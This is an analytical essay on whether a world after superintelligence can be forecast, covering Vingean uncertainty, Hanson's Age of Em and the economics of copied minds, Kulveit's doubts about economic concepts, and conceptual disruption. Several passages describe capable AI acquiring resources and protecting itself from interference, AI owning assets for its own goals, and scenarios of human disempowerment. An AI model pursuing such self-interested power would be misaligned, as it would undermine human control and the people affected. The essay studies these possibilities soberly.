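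Yudkowsky calls this situation Vingean uncertainty. The more capable you think a mind is, the less sure you are of its exact actions and the surer you are of their final result. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Suppose that, for each position, you assign a probability to every move the chess program Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your predictions for any single move are the same for both opponents, but over a whole game you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

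To see why, suppose you unknowingly give a total of 10 per cent probability to moves that are serious blunders. RandomBlue will then blunder about one turn in ten, so its chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. Deep Blue will rarely make those moves, because its search exposes them as mistakes. So if RandomBlue gives away its queen, you have been lucky, but if Deep Blue does, you should suspect a trap.

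None of this is unique to intelligence. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared intelligence to a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. But a thermostat cannot keep a room warm if the heater is too small, and a superintelligence will likewise reach its goal only if that goal is achievable.

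Chess suits Yudkowsky's reply unusually well because a game can end in only three ways and the rules limit what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015) acknowledges in *Cognitive uncontainability* that the wider world is different. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would not be confined by the rules of a game.

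A more serious difficulty for qualitative forecasts is that many of a technology's social consequences are side effects of how it achieves its result. We can predict that a friend will reach the airport without knowing whether he will run red lights on the way. Similarly, we could predict that a machine will cure cancer without knowing what will happen to hospitals or who will own the treatment.

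### Unknown goals and rival minds

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals require many of the same intermediate steps. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver is going can still predict that the driver will refuel when the tank is nearly empty and avoid driving into the river, because almost any journey requires a working car. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If people found superconducting cables in it, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for.

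This is a reason to expect capable minds to acquire energy and materials and to protect themselves from interference. It does not establish how much energy, material or protection they would want, since a modest goal may require little.

Rivalry creates a different problem. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, a spectator cannot predict the winner from knowing that both are trying to win. A contest can also end in a way that none of the contestants wanted. In 1998, Vinge described two states that each believe the first to build a superintelligence will win outright, and that take greater risks as the race nears its end. He thought this could lead to human extinction.

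In other cases, rivalry makes outcomes easier to predict. If ten drivers are looking for the last parking space in a street, nobody can say who will get it, but it will almost certainly be taken soon. Economists predict that many competing sellers of identical goods will end up charging about what the goods cost to make, without needing to know what each seller will spend the money on. These forecasts require separate agents who want the same scarce thing, and minds that could merge might not stay separate.

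### The exchange hosted by Hanson

In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Vinge said his earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine. Hanson's commentators more often attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

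Vinge compared people facing minds more capable than ours to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot form abstract ideas, whereas people can. He saw little reason why new concepts of mind could not be explained to people, and added that groups already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the gap to the one between an old computer and a newer one with more memory and a faster processor.

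The physicist Michael Nielsen had considered a possible counterexample that July. He suggested that no ordinary computer that could exist in our universe could simulate even a modest quantum computer. But in *Re: The Singularity* (Nielsen, 1998) he agreed that this was not the relevant sense of "incomprehensible". People can know what kind of machine a quantum computer is even if they cannot reproduce what it does.

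Hanson's argument is convincing about understanding but less so about foresight. The ability to follow an explanation does not help a forecaster until someone has given one. Hardly anyone in 1600 could have described calculus, though many students today learn it within a year.

Physical limits are more useful to a forecaster, because people can discover them in advance. Nielsen gave several examples in his comment for Hanson. Relativity very probably rules out signalling faster than light. In 1982 physicists used only facts they had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve certain problems efficiently. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and measure objectively might be attainable after the Singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear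 exceptions. Nielsen was less confident about political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even today.

Chaos also limits prediction. The research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 collisions it has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5^12), enough to turn an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of the disks. No mind could predict the ball's path beyond that point. But a skilled player can still keep the ball in play by reacting to where it goes, so it is sometimes possible to control a system without being able to predict it.

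Max More, a philosopher, argued that economic constraints would slow any transformation. A superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. Hanson added that a single gain in intelligence would raise output once but not permanently speed up its growth, and that the easiest improvements would probably come first. Vinge was not persuaded. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested that superhuman minds would still have to deal with everyone else, Vinge replied that they would soon have their own infrastructure. These arguments are mainly about speed. A slow transformation can still end in an unfamiliar world, although it gives forecasters time to correct their mistakes.

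The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable, but he suspected that there might not be several of them. He therefore proposed that forecasters also ask what values a superintelligence's creators were likely to give it, because with advanced technology it would rearrange the world to suit those values. He recognised that the creators might make a mistake, and that someone who knew the values might still be unable to work out what sort of world would best satisfy them.

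Bostrom pointed out that if nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well. This explains why the question matters, but it is not evidence that Vinge was wrong.

Vinge's strongest supporter was Yudkowsky, who had not yet developed his reply to the event horizon thesis. In 1998 he argued that people import assumptions from evolution, everyday physics and game theory into their forecasts, and that none of these would survive. He questioned whether the new world would contain conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one distinguishable agent. That remains a good objection to forecasts based on competition. The writer Damien Broderick accepted a weaker version of Vinge's view, that there would be a barrier to confident forecasts of technology, but he wanted people to think harder about the path towards it. *A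 critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight of the comments but omits Yudkowsky's, which makes Vinge look more isolated than he was.

Vinge softened his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He also now took seriously a more modest picture, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but can draw on extraordinarily good intuition. In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a message to the list, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found little to object to in the new wording.

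The new wording is easier to defend but harder to test. Nielsen had the same problem in a later blog post, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He treated the step from superintelligence to an "utterly unrecognizable" world as a separate event, and thought a reasonable person could give it a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. When a reader objected that the continents would still be recognisable, Nielsen agreed that the phrase was too vague.

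### What can still be said

Statements about constraints are the safest because they do not depend on what a mind wants or how it works. They mostly rule futures out, but they can also describe one. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, which would feel like almost six years to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. If such minds lived on both planets, they would probably have to make most decisions locally.

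Statements about incentives are less secure, and they work best in the conditional form that Popper allowed. If many separate minds compete for a limited supply of energy, those that waste it will tend to lose out. Hanson later based a book, *The Age of Em*, on such reasoning. The forecast fails if one mind controls everything or if energy is not scarce, so a forecaster also has to judge how likely those conditions are.

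A forecaster can sometimes also predict the direction of change. If a very capable mind is trying to make computing cheaper, computing will probably get cheaper, even though nobody can say what the new machines will look like. The chess argument only rules out predicting the particular strategies and inventions, which become harder to guess as the gap in ability grows.

A superintelligence's values are hard to predict, even though they may be easy to understand. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. High intelligence does not make a mind want park benches or anything else in particular. Its values would depend on how people built it, including choices they have not yet made and errors they might not notice. Such a mind would probably gather resources, but any more specific forecast of where it will take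 the world can be no more reliable than the forecaster's knowledge of what it values.

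## Do the concepts of present social science still apply after a transformation?

Forecasts about competing minds and scarce energy rely on economics, which developed as a study of people who work, trade and own things. Hanson thinks economics can also describe a world of artificial minds in considerable detail. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks some basic economic concepts may not fit such a world. If he is right, a forecaster could calculate everything correctly and still be wrong about the character of the change.

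### One new technology, many old theories

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes a single new technology, the brain emulation or "em", and works out what would follow. To make an em, engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run a computer model that processes signals in the same way. The em would remember being that person and could talk and work as the person did. Hanson compares this to using an emulator to run old software on a new computer, which works even if nobody understands the software.

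He then applies the textbook results of one discipline after another, starting with physics and ending with sociology and psychology. In the book's *Introduction* he contrasts this approach with that of futurists who "try to invent the new social sciences they imagine are needed". The resulting world consists of a few dense, hot cities. Computer hardware takes up about half their volume, and pipes for cooling and transport take up the other half. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. The era might last only a year or two, which would feel like millennia to its inhabitants.

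Whether present concepts still apply depends largely on the technology. Ems are human minds on different hardware, so human psychology is more likely to apply to them than to an AI designed from scratch. Hanson also assumes that nobody can edit ems much. In an interview, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* (Fitch), he said that people could copy them, erase them and change their speed, but do little else. He assumes competitive markets with light regulation, and he describes the new era once it has settled down, which he thinks is easier to predict than the transition. Where nobody knows why a human practice exists, as with swearing, he assumes that ems will probably continue it.

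The book is therefore one long conditional forecast of the kind Popper allowed. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked critics to set aside how likely ems are and judge whether his forecasts follow from standard theory if ems exist. Fitch notes that Hanson put the odds of the book being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. Most of the forecasts could still be right, because few of them depend on one another. If 100 independent forecasts are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 1 in 38,000, but about 90 of them probably will.

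### From cheap copies to low wages

The book's central economic forecast is that wages will fall to roughly the cost of running a worker. Hanson had reached this conclusion by 1994, in *If Uploads Come First*, where he also expected total wealth to rise.

Suppose an em costs $2,000 a year to run, including hardware, energy and cooling, and $100,000 to train as an accountant. A firm trains one em and makes 10,000 copies. Every copy has the full training, so training adds only $10 to the cost of each. If accountants earn $50,000 a year, each copy brings in almost $48,000 more than it costs, so firms will keep making copies.

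High pay attracts more human accountants too, but they need years of schooling and only some people can do the job. Firms can add ems as fast as factories can build computers to run them. Economists call this an elastic supply of labour, meaning that a small rise in pay greatly increases the number of workers. The new copies compete with the old ones for clients, and pay falls until another copy would barely earn enough to cover its costs.

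Hanson described the result to Gizmodo in words that amount to this formula:

*w* ≈ *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*

Here *w* is the wage, *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *c* is the extra payment needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. *c* matters because a firm with the only suitable em could charge far more than its costs. Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost.

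Most extra pay for talent would disappear as well, because a brilliant em costs as little to copy as a mediocre one. In a passage reproduced on Econlib, Hanson infers that employers who now hire few lawyers because of the expense would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. For this to happen, he adds, enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not have organised to avoid competing with one another. Governments could also prevent the fall in wages by limiting copying worldwide, though Hanson thinks this would require a lot of surveillance.

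This is Malthus's argument applied to software. Output has grown faster than the human population since his time, but it would no longer outpace a population that factories could manufacture. The economist Bryan Caplan, one of the book's harshest critics, agrees that the Malthusian model would work for minds that people can copy.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the same reasoning to AGI, without assuming brain emulations. It uses the standard result that adding workers lowers what each extra worker produces unless capital or technology grows too. In one textbook version, output is *AK*^(1/3)*L*^(2/3), where *A* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Wages are then proportional to *A*(*K*/*L*)^(1/3). If AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while capital and technology stay the same, wages fall to about 22 per cent of their old level, but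 they do not fall if capital also grows a hundredfold.

Rising wages in the early years would be consistent with the forecast. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers first take only the jobs they do best, which makes human work more valuable and raises wages. Wages can fall later, once computers do most jobs. People who own land, shares or machines could still live well, as Hanson and Caplan agreed in an exchange on Econlib, but people who own nothing would depend on charity or the state.

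It is less clear whether the ems themselves would be poor. Hanson says that wealth per em will fall greatly, but Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, argues that ems could just as plausibly be called rich people with high living expenses. They would live in beautiful virtual surroundings, free of hunger and disease, and spend nearly all their income on staying switched on. The reviewer doubts that any objective unit of value could settle this. So the forecast that wages will be close to the cost of hardware is fairly precise, but "poor" is hard to apply to ems because the category comes from a world in which low pay usually means bad food and housing.

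### Whose brains would employers copy?

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, published ten criticisms of the book on Econlib in June 2016. One challenges its whole method, because Hanson often infers how ems will behave from how people behave in the same situation. But employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why they would not choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. If they did, comparisons with ordinary people would be misleading.

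In a later Econlib post (2016), he concluded that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would then be wrong. He wrote that everything depended on whom employers copied and that "there is absolutely no simple standard academic theory of that".

Hanson replied that most of the book does not depend on how docile ems are. His examples included low wages, fast growth, career length, city size, and training a few ems and copying them many times. He added in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that human workers have also varied a great deal. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, yet historians understand them by analogy with people today.

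Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan went through them line by line in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* and judged the book "only 80% wrong". Hanson, going by Caplan's comments, counted 63 per cent wrong in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, and said half of those errors came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be like robots.

In the five pages he marked, Caplan agreed that few people could compete with ems for wages, but he rejected nearly everything about how ems would form groups, see themselves and disagree with one another. He also doubted the forecast of giant cities, for reasons unrelated to personality. Forecasts based on the cost of copying held up much better under his changed assumption than forecasts about social life, though five pages marked by an opponent are weak evidence about a long book.

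The two also disagreed about whether ems would be slaves. Caplan thought they would be, because most people would not regard them as human and their creators would control the conditions in which they woke up. Hanson answered that the first scans would probably destroy the original brain, so volunteers would want some assurance of good treatment. He also argued that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. An owner gains what a slave produces minus the slave's upkeep, and that difference is small if free ems already work for little more than their own upkeep.

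Caplan suggested that owners could use threats to make ems work harder. Hanson cited research showing that threats of pain work only for the most routine physical labour. But Caplan pointed out in *The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He offered Stalin's nuclear scientists as a counterexample, though one case cannot show what usually happens. His objection to the research is stronger, because its findings may not apply to ems who cannot quit.

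Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month, partly because growth has sped up enormously twice before, with farming and with industry. Caplan made a similar complaint about this forecast, accusing Hanson of mechanically applying growth theory to a situation "the model was never designed to handle". An engineer who knows how far a spring stretches under one kilogram cannot assume it will stretch a thousand times as far under a tonne. But Caplan's own estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling, rests on what he calls common-sense scepticism, which would also have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

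### Six concepts that AI could break

Hanson and Caplan disagree about ems, but both discuss them in terms of wages, owners and workers. Kulveit argued in February 2026 that economists should not take such concepts for granted when they write about a world with AGI. He says that an economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and that the mathematics is usually right but it is hard to choose what to include. Economists have mostly been safe in assuming that new technology changes the numbers but not the structure of their models, even when technologists predicted that the internet would remake society. Kulveit thinks that AGI will change the structure too.

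Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed some of the same topics a month later in a lecture, *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He was more optimistic about repairing the theory.

Kulveit's first example is the consumer. Firms buy things too, but economists assume that firms' profits eventually reach people, who spend the money on what they want. An AI that owned assets and had its own goals would not fit this picture. Suppose it bought a power station to keep itself running. Statisticians could count the purchase as an investment or as the AI's consumption. Total output could rise sharply while people's living standards stayed the same. This problem would arise only if AI systems came to control substantial resources for their own purposes.

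Preferences are the second example. Economists usually treat what people want as fairly stable and already formed before they enter a shop. Kulveit compares people dealing with a far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with parents, who can often change what the child wants just by explaining the consequences. Leigh describes a milder version that has already begun. In one survey, 74 per cent of customers in the Asia-Pacific region said they used AI tools to find, track or learn about products. If a chatbot helps someone decide what to want, the purchase is weaker evidence of what is good for that person. Advertisers have long influenced preferences, so this is a difference of degree, but a large enough difference could make consumer choice useless as a measure of welfare.

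Property requires someone to enforce it. As Kulveit points out, owning something often means that a state or company keeps a row in a database, and that row is worth something only while a government can and will defend it. Hanson's forecast that people will retire comfortably on their investments therefore depends on a political forecast that ems will respect those investments. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, and about 100 generations passed in one human year, the chance of a seizure that year would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.995^100). Hanson answered that he had offered only a reasonable hope.

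The concept of a firm depends on the cost of making deals. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because giving instructions to employees is sometimes cheaper than negotiating with outsiders for every task. A firm grows until doing one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from outsiders. AI could make both much cheaper, so we can't tell from the theory whether firms will grow or shrink. Leigh thinks some work now done inside firms may move to markets, because AI agents can search, bargain and draft contracts for almost nothing. Hanson expects firms run by brain emulations to be larger than today's, because fast-thinking managers can coordinate more people. Kulveit thinks the change is unpredictable and that "firm" may become a less coherent concept.

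Models of competition also assume that someone can count the competitors. If a million copies of one AI bid for a building, they could count as a million bidders or as one. Hanson groups all copies of one person into a "clan", which is legally responsible for its members and can negotiate on their behalf. He expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, which would leave plenty of competition. But if five companies ran nearly all the world's AI workers, they could keep the price of that work well above its cost, and Hanson's wage formula would fail.

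The last distinction, between capital and labour, roughly matches the one between things and people. A tractor makes a farmer more productive but cannot learn a new job as a person can. AI can learn new jobs and, unlike people, can be manufactured. Slavery also blurred the line between things and people, because the law treated slaves as property.

The choice of category can reverse a forecast. Hanson predicts that the share of world income going to wages will rise, because he counts what ems earn as wages. An economist who classed the same ems as equipment would call their earnings a return on capital and predict that labour's share will collapse. Both would be describing the same cities and work, so a reader who knew only the forecast for labour's share could badly misunderstand what either expected.

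### Repairing the models

Kulveit recommends either broadening a model or narrowing it. Broadening means asking what each assumption depends on. An economist who assumes stable property would have to ask what kind of government could protect it, then what weapons that government and its rivals would have. The answers would be probabilities, and finding them would require help from several other disciplines. Narrowing means studying one mechanism under stated assumptions and saying clearly where the results do and don't apply.

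He objects to presenting a narrow model as a general forecast. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The probability that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. This is only an illustration, because assumptions about AI are probably correlated to some extent, and a conclusion can be true even if one of its assumptions is wrong.

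The theory of comparative advantage can remain true and still mislead. It shows that a less productive worker can still find useful work because the more productive one has limited time. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires a secretary, since an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. Some economists infer that people will keep their jobs however good AI becomes. But if the lawyer is software, the firm can start another copy to do the typing, and the secretary cannot earn more than that copy costs. Kulveit says this limit could be 10,000 times less than the minimum wage, at which point the trouble of employing a person would outweigh the benefit. Hanson reached much the same conclusion from supply and demand, so the fault is in how economists apply the theory.

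One reader made the good objection that Kulveit's essay did not show which published conclusions fail, and that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking share for human labour seemed to hold even if AIs are consumers and preferences can change. Kulveit replied with two examples that the essay had already named in a footnote, Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He put the chance that their central unstated assumptions hold at about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, respectively, but did not derive either figure in his reply. He named Anton Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake. Another economist largely agreed with Kulveit and complained that academic reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions. This economist has worked on a model that divides the economy into hardware and software instead of capital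 and labour.

Economists can learn a lot about a transformed economy from existing concepts if they examine them carefully. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run* considers the idea that people will always pay for things only a person can provide, such as live performances, and that this will keep labour's share of income high. It gives several reasons for doubt, including that many other goods may stay scarce and that people may have to give up something far better to spend an evening at a concert. The argument uses ordinary consumer theory throughout and assumes that the consumers are human. AI consumers might not care whether a person was singing.

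Leigh's lecture is the most systematic attempt to revise the concepts of social science. For each of eight subjects, he identifies an assumption that AI weakens and suggests what might become scarce instead.

| Subject | Usual assumption | What may become scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology raises productivity generally | Tasks that resist automation |
| Wages | Education supplies scarce thinking ability | Judgement under uncertainty |
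| Education | Good work shows that a student has learned | Trustworthy measures of ability |
| Contracts | Incentives discipline human agents | Correctly specified goals |
| Expertise | Information is scarce and comes with judgement | People who will take responsibility |
| Welfare | Choices reveal existing preferences | Reliable evidence of what benefits people |
| Innovation | Valuable ideas are scarce | The ability to choose among ideas |
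| Trade | Exports reflect each country's own resources and skills | The ability to combine people with AI |

The first row limits Hanson's wage argument to cases where copies can do every task. Leigh discusses models in which the quality of a product is calculated by multiplying together the quality of each task. Suppose there are ten tasks, each done at 90 per cent of perfect quality. The product is then 35 per cent as good as it could be (0.9^10), and perfecting one task raises that by about 4 percentage points. If AI perfects the other nine, perfecting the last one adds 10 points. The person who does that task has become more valuable, and their pay may rise.

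Leigh concludes that economic frameworks "rarely collapse" and that economists usually extend them. The history of economics supports him, but economists often extended their frameworks only after a change had happened, which helped explain the change but not forecast it. For example, industrial laboratories were already about a century old when Paul Romer published his theory that deliberate research drives economic growth, in 1990.

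Leigh and Kulveit also consider different kinds of AI. In Leigh's lecture, AI agents act for people, who remain the owners and consumers, while Kulveit writes about systems that might take over those roles. If AI turns out to be a "normal technology" that spreads slowly and stays under human control, as some researchers expect, Leigh's repairs may be enough for decades.

### Resistance, and forecasts that change what happens

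Kulveit has faced a similar charge of leaving things out. In 2025 he and several colleagues published a scenario of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a related scenario, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down.

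Jedlička argues that one thing missing is interpretation, since people respond to what they think is happening. If a company dismisses 5,000 workers after a bad investment and the public blames AI, the political effect may be the same as if AI had taken the jobs. He argues that organised conflict is also missing. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a future struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

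These examples suggest that resistance is likely, but they do not show that it would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and his colleagues considered revolt but assumed that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. That assumption is open to challenge, but the history of hand-loom weavers does not show whether it is right.

Some of Jedlička's mechanisms can also lead to opposite outcomes. People may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, or they may feel controlled and rebel. Without an account of when each will happen, almost any outcome would be consistent with the mechanisms. He concedes that he has not turned them into a procedure for building scenarios, or fully specified the conditions under which each mechanism becomes decisive.

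Even so, his argument suggests that present social science should work fairly well until AI transforms society, because the people reacting to AI will still be ordinary people in unions, parties and companies, which sociologists have studied for more than a century. Hanson's book is mainly about the settled era afterwards, but people's reactions during the transition could determine whether that era arrives.

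Those reactions include responses to forecasts. A sound bank may fail if depositors hear that it will and rush to withdraw their money. Marx's prediction of class conflict helped inspire movements that tried to bring about what he had predicted. A forecast can also turn out false because it alarms people into preventing the outcome.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. Society's reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or slow regulation alone would not qualify. It could come before any technical breakthrough. It might prevent the technological singularity, or the technology might arrive anyway.

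A forecaster can sometimes allow for the audience's reaction. Suppose an AI disaster has an 80 per cent chance if nobody expects it, but warnings lead people to take precautions, so that announcing a probability *p* changes the true probability to 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Announcing 80 per cent would lower the true figure to 32 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the public's reaction changes smoothly with the announcement.

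The result can fail if people react suddenly. Suppose they ignore any warning of 50 per cent or less, leaving the true probability at 80 per cent, but take drastic action after any higher warning, cutting it to 20 per cent. Then no number the forecaster announces can be correct. Jedlička expects reactions to AI to involve such thresholds, because people often join a movement only once enough others have.

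The calculation also requires a known list of outcomes and a good estimate of how people will respond. A qualitative forecaster may have neither, because a public response can create institutions or conflicts that nobody had listed. Jedlička accepts that the timing and character of a social singularity would be hard to predict, as they have been for revolutions. His theory gives a reason to expect that fear or hope about AI could change its course, but it does not show whether the result would be a ban, a civil conflict or a faster race to build it.

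## Can the categories for interpreting the future be prepared in advance?

If AI could make concepts such as "firm" and "labour" hard to apply, one response is to work out better ones before they are needed. The philosophers Alfred Schütz and Arthur Danto both gave reasons to think that people can understand events only after they happen. Their arguments show that people often cannot say what a particular event was until later, but not that they must also wait to form the general concept they will eventually apply to it.

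### Foresight as imagined hindsight

In *Tiresias, or our knowledge of future events* (1959), the philosopher and sociologist Schütz argued that people ordinarily foresee an event by imagining that they are looking back on it. Someone planning a journey, for example, pictures it as already made and then works out the steps. He called this "retrospection anticipated in phantasy" in an earlier essay, which Augier (2001) quotes in *Typicality and Novelty*.

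People imagine a future event as a type of event. Schütz's example was posting a letter. The sender expects that strangers called postmen will do what postmen typically do, and that the letter will arrive within a typically reasonable time. The sender cannot know which postman will carry the letter or at what hour it will arrive until it happens. The sender may also have the wrong type in mind. If the postman steals the letter, the steps that seemed to begin a delivery were part of a theft.

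All of these types come from past experience. Augier notes that Schütz largely set novelty aside and did not explain where new types come from, but people can make a type for something that has never happened by combining familiar ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred countries from claiming the Moon as territory two years before anyone walked on it, and its drafters needed only the ideas of territory, a claim and the Moon.

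### Who knew that the Thirty Years War had begun?

Danto, an American philosopher, imagined an Ideal Chronicler who records everything that happens at the moment it happens. In May 1618 the Chronicler would have recorded that Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors out of a window, but could not have recorded that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for statements like the second, which describe one event by referring to a later one.

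*What did Danto show?* separates two reasons why a description may have to wait. Sometimes the facts are not yet settled, and sometimes nobody present has the concept. Charles Darwin's visit to a Welsh valley in 1831 illustrates the second reason. He and the geologist Adam Sedgwick searched the rocks for fossils and did not notice the scratched stone, perched boulders and moraines that a glacier had left around them. The facts about the valley were already settled, and Darwin later wrote that the evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

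*What did Danto show?* lists the Thirty Years War under both reasons, but it is hard to see which concept was missing. Anyone in 1618 could have understood the phrase "a war that lasts thirty years", and could even have agreed to count the events in Prague as its beginning if fighting broke out and went on until 1648. Danto's own example therefore does little to rule out preparing categories in advance. The Darwin example is harder, because it involves the kind of conceptual innovation that MacIntyre thought nobody could predict. Even so, people in the Swiss Alps had already connected similar boulders with glaciers, so the idea existed but had not reached Wales.

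Danto himself drew a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can have historical knowledge of events before they occur. In *Danto's Dialectic*, Haddock finds an ambiguity in this reasoning. Knowing an event's historical significance requires knowing what came after it, but it does not follow that the person who knows must live after it. Danto also argued that people can act to make forecasts about themselves false. Haddock accepts a limited version of this argument, that a belief about the future is not knowledge if someone could easily have made it false, even if it turns out true. But many beliefs about the future cannot be falsified so easily, so he concludes that Danto found limits to historical foreknowledge but did not prove it impossible.

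The philosopher Louis Mink, who was sympathetic to Danto, described those limits well. People may be able to predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many will leave, when, or where they will go. The same event is predictable when described simply as "migration", a category people can have ready, but not when described in that much detail.

Danto's argument suggests that it is hard to know in advance which categories later generations will want. On Haddock's reading, an event's historical significance depends on its relation to later events that interest historians. Someone could therefore prepare a clear category that fits what happens, and later generations might still not use it.

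### How technology disrupts concepts

Philosophers of technology have recently studied how such changes in categories come about. Hopster et al. (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, define a conceptual disruption as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise it. They distinguish three forms:

- In a conceptual gap, people have no suitable concept. If a baby develops in an artificial womb, "giving birth" is an odd name for taking it out, since birth normally involves two living beings.
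- In a conceptual overlap, more than one concept seems to fit. People respond to some social robots as though they were alive while knowing that they are not.
- In a conceptual misalignment, people apply an existing concept easily but would object to the results if they thought about them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that treating robots as beings that people can wrong would make societies harder to govern.

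The classification is loose, because people may disagree about whether a given case is a gap or an overlap. It also depends on whose concepts are involved, so a robot that seems alive is less puzzling in a culture that already attributes agency to objects. Much new technology disrupts no concepts. For example, people extended "privacy" to genetic data without much trouble, as "genetic privacy".

### Could "brain death" have been ready earlier?

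The standard example of conceptual disruption is the mechanical ventilator. Without artificial support, the brain dies from lack of blood when the heart stops, and when the brain dies, breathing stops and then the heart does. According to *Defining Death Anew*, traditional definitions of death therefore did not separate brain failure from heart failure.

In 1952 doctors in Copenhagen used artificial ventilation during a polio epidemic and halved the death rate. Doctors soon found that they could keep the rest of a body working long after the brain had stopped. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* recounts that in 1959 the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon named this condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. Such patients seemed dead by one test but alive by another. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes the effect on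 clinicians and relatives as "normative disorientation". They did not know whether switching off the machine would be killing. In 1968, the year after the first human heart transplant, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that patients in "irreversible coma" should count as dead. *Death pluralism* reports that at least 83 countries now have rules for determining death in this way.

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, observe that before ventilators there was no need for the concept of brain death. The lack of need explains why nobody worked on the concept, but does not show that it was impossible to do so. In 1902 the American surgeon Harvey Cushing described a patient whose breathing stopped because of a brain tumour but whose heart kept beating for 23 hours with artificial respiration. Any reader of that report could have asked what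 to call a patient who stayed in that state for a year. By 1957 doctors were asking this question, and an anaesthetist put it to Pope Pius XII, who answered that it was for doctors to define the moment of death.

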